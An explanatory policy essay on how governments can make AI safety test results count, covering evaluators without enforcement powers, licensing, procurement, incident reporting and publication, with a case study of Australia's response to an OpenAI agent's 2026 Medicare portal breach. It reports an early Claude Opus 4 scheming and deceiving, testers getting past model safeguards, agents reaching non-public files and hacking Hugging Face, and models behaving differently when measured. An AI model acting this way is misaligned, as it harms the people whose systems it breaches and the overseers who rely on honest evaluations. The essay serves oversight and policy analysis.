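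In 2025 Apollo Research, a private evaluator, tested an early version of Claude Opus 4 and advised Anthropic not to release it, even internally, because it schemed and deceived too readily. Anthropic attributed most of this behaviour to a fault it had since corrected, and released a later version. Apollo's advice was unusually blunt, but Anthropic still decided whether the correction was good enough.

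### Findings without a known effect

The British and American institutes tested an upgraded version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet in 2024. The American testers got past its built-in safeguards in most cases, using methods that were already public. The institutes published their report four weeks after Anthropic released the model, and no public account links a change in the model to this finding.

In May 2024 the British institute reported that basic tricks could defeat the safeguards of all five models it had examined. It didn't name the models, so customers couldn't avoid the weakest one and outsiders couldn't check whether its developer had fixed it.

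The tests that Anthropic and OpenAI ran on each other's models in 2025 also had no clear effect. Anthropic found "concerning behavior" in OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-4.1, especially when users asked for help with misuse. Both companies said publicly that their newer models had improved, according to PYMNTS, but better models were coming regardless of the tests.

### Testing bodies without powers

Eleven of the twenty jurisdictions that Schwab and colleagues studied have a body that evaluates AI, but only the EU's AI Office can act on what it finds. Of the nine bodies the researchers classed as dedicated AI regulators, five can't enforce anything: the British, Canadian, German, Indian and Australian institutes.

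Results often don't reach anyone who could act on them either. Fewer than a quarter of the provisions on risk assessment require the assessor to share the result with a named authority, and 65% expressly don't. Governments are also building evaluation capacity faster than they are imposing duties. Twenty-three of the 136 provisions on evaluation set up institutes, toolkits or testing programmes without requiring anyone to be tested.

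The British institute may have gained access more easily because it can't fine companies or block releases. A company has less to fear from showing such an institute a model without safeguards. An institute that could block releases might see only what the law required companies to show.

Aviation safety shows one way to avoid this problem. The US National Transportation Safety Board investigates accidents but can't order an airline or a regulator to change anything. However, the transport department must answer each of the board's recommendations in writing within 90 days. A government could similarly keep its AI institute out of enforcement while requiring developers, or a separate regulator, to reply to the institute's findings.

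### Four ways to make a finding count

A government can refuse to buy a model that fails, as with Japan's checks for government suppliers. The Australian state of New South Wales requires its agencies to assess whether a system can be shut down without resistance and whether it shows signs of deception or self-preservation. A company that doesn't want the contract can ignore such rules. Financial supervisors can set similar rules for private buyers. The central bank of the United Arab Emirates, for example, tells licensed firms to have outsiders review the cybersecurity of their AI suppliers every year.

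*Licensing.* In most countries a drug company can't sell a medicine until a regulator has accepted its trial results. A licence for frontier models would work the same way, and it is the only one of the four that lets a test result stop a release. The closest example Schwab and colleagues found is in the EU, where the AI Office itself assesses some systems built on general-purpose models before they are sold. Licensing has the same weakness as any threat to close a market, and it needs a clear definition of failure.

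Incident reporting rules can require a developer to report what went wrong even if no outsider examined the model beforehand. This helps a country with few testers of its own. But the duty applies only after an incident has happened, and it depends on the developer noticing.

An institute can publish its results without any legal power, and customers, journalists and foreign regulators can use them. The threat of publication is weaker if the institute needs the developer's permission to publish or fears losing access to the next model. METR's terms at Anthropic deal with the need for permission, and a government could ask for the same terms.

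For a small country acting alone, reporting duties and publication are probably the most practical options, because neither requires it to give up access to the model. Procurement adds some pressure where the state is a large customer. Licensing makes sense mainly for the EU or a group of countries whose combined market the developer would not want to lose.

### Australia and the Medicare portal

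Australia's influence came from an incident early on 19 June 2026. An internal OpenAI agent told to research medical spending reached non-public files on a statistics portal of Medicare, the national health insurance scheme. OpenAI said it found no evidence that the agent had seen patient records or personal information.

Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) sets out the dates from documents tabled in the Australian parliament. OpenAI's security team had recorded the incident by 12 August, during a review of past test and training runs. On 10 September the company emailed Services Australia, the agency responsible for Medicare, at an address for tip-offs from the public. Staff there saw the message the next day. The prime minister's office and Australia's AI Safety Institute heard of the incident nine days after the email.

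The delay therefore had three parts: 54 days before OpenAI recorded the incident, another 29 before it told anyone in Australia, and nine more before the news reached the top of government. A duty to report within 72 hours, like the GDPR's rule for data breaches, would have shortened only the second part, from 29 days to three, reducing the total from 92 days to 66. Cutting the rest would have required better monitoring at OpenAI and faster handling of reports in Canberra.

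OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, apologised at a parliamentary hearing in Sydney on 6 October. Altman had declined to appear, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare* (2026). Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry* reports that Kwon agreed Australia might never have discovered the breach if OpenAI hadn't reported it. Anthropic told the same hearing that it had searched its records and found no similar Australian cases, but the committee had no way to check this.

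### What Australia obtained

According to KBC's *OpenAI admits response to Australian government hacks ‘not good enough’*, Kwon said OpenAI now monitors models in real time during tests and raises an alarm if one uses the internet in a way it shouldn't. Staff can then stop the training run. OpenAI also promised to notify victims at once, even before it fully understands an incident, and to set up a local task force. It had recently told the New South Wales government about another breach within 48 hours.

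If the account is accurate, these changes affect how OpenAI trains and tests models, an earlier stage than most foreign laws reach. It is less clear how much Australia caused them. OpenAI would probably have improved its monitoring anyway. It found the Medicare incident through a review of its records that was already under way after its agents hacked Hugging Face, and it has notified more than 100 organisations worldwide. The promise of early notice owes more to Australia, since Kwon presented it as a lesson from this case.

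Australia also got OpenAI's public support for mandatory incident reporting, which will make it harder for the company to lobby against such a law.

On 12 October the parliamentary committee sent the government its early advice. According to Xinhua's *Australian inquiry calls for independent safety checks of AI companies* (2026), the committee wanted the government to place independent experts inside leading AI companies, and to let companies train new models in Australia only if security agencies get early access to them. Australia has some leverage to set that condition because OpenAI is involved in a large data centre outside Sydney, but a developer could avoid it by training its models elsewhere.

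The government announced its own plans on 10 November, when it accepted all 18 recommendations of a rapid review by its agencies. The recommendation on incident reporting is only that the government "consider" making it mandatory, according to Bot Mutiny's *Australia to Require AI Incident Reporting and Weigh Criminal Law Changes* (2026), although some press reports said it would become mandatory. EconoTimes' *Australia Accepts 18 AI Review Recommendations on Cyber Risks* (2026) notes that the review created no new duty and set no start date. Ministers made a firmer promise of legislation that would oblige frontier companies to report incidents rapidly and allow independent evaluation, with a new regulator to impose penalties, according to iTnews' *Gov proposes AI safety regulator*. The government plans to introduce the legislation in 2027.

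Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* reports that under this plan, the AI Safety Institute would do the testing and the regulator would enforce the rules. That would give one of the five powerless institutes an enforcer to report to. The plan would also go further than the EU's AI Act on independent testing. Another recommendation is that officials consider a criminal offence for companies that fail to take reasonable steps to prevent their models from causing harm.

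OpenAI has paid no penalty. The Australian Federal Police opened no investigation because nobody had formally reported a crime, according to HeadTopics' *Australia to introduce mandatory AI safety standards and criminal penalties*. The government hasn't published the review's findings, and the November plans don't yet give it access to a model.

So far Australia has gained an apology, information, a promise of faster warnings, and political support at home for a new law. It got these only because of an embarrassing incident that the developer chose to disclose, and a country can't plan on either the incident or the disclosure.

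### The seismologists who prepared for a test ban

Governments can also prepare their testing methods before the most powerful countries agree to any rules. In 1976 the disarmament conference in Geneva set up the Group of Scientific Experts on a proposal from Sweden, which had good seismologists but no nuclear weapons. The group, whose members included Americans and Russians, studied how countries could share seismic recordings to detect underground nuclear tests. It kept to technical questions and left governments to judge whether the monitoring would be good enough for a treaty.

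Talks between the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain on a complete test ban stopped in 1980, but the seismologists carried on. In 1984 they ran a trial in which more than 30 countries exchanged measurements. A second large trial in 1991 used data centres in Canberra, Moscow, Stockholm and Washington and exchanged the recordings themselves. A third began in 1995, while diplomats were negotiating the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty, and became the basis of the treaty's monitoring system.

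Negotiations began only in 1994, 18 years after the group was formed, and took less than three years. Scientists from rival countries had already used a seismic network together and learned where it failed, so the diplomats didn't have to design one from nothing or argue over whether it could work.

AI institutes could copy much of this. They could agree on how to report a result, practise sending each other urgent findings, and keep the political question of how much risk is acceptable out of the technical work. The International Network of institutes already does some of it, but without China, whereas the seismologists' work included both superpowers.

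The comparison also fails in more basic ways. An unreleased model emits no signal that foreigners can record. Some models, unlike explosions, behave differently when they are being measured. The seismologists' main task stayed the same for 18 years, while the hacking tasks of 2025 became too easy for developers' newest models within months.
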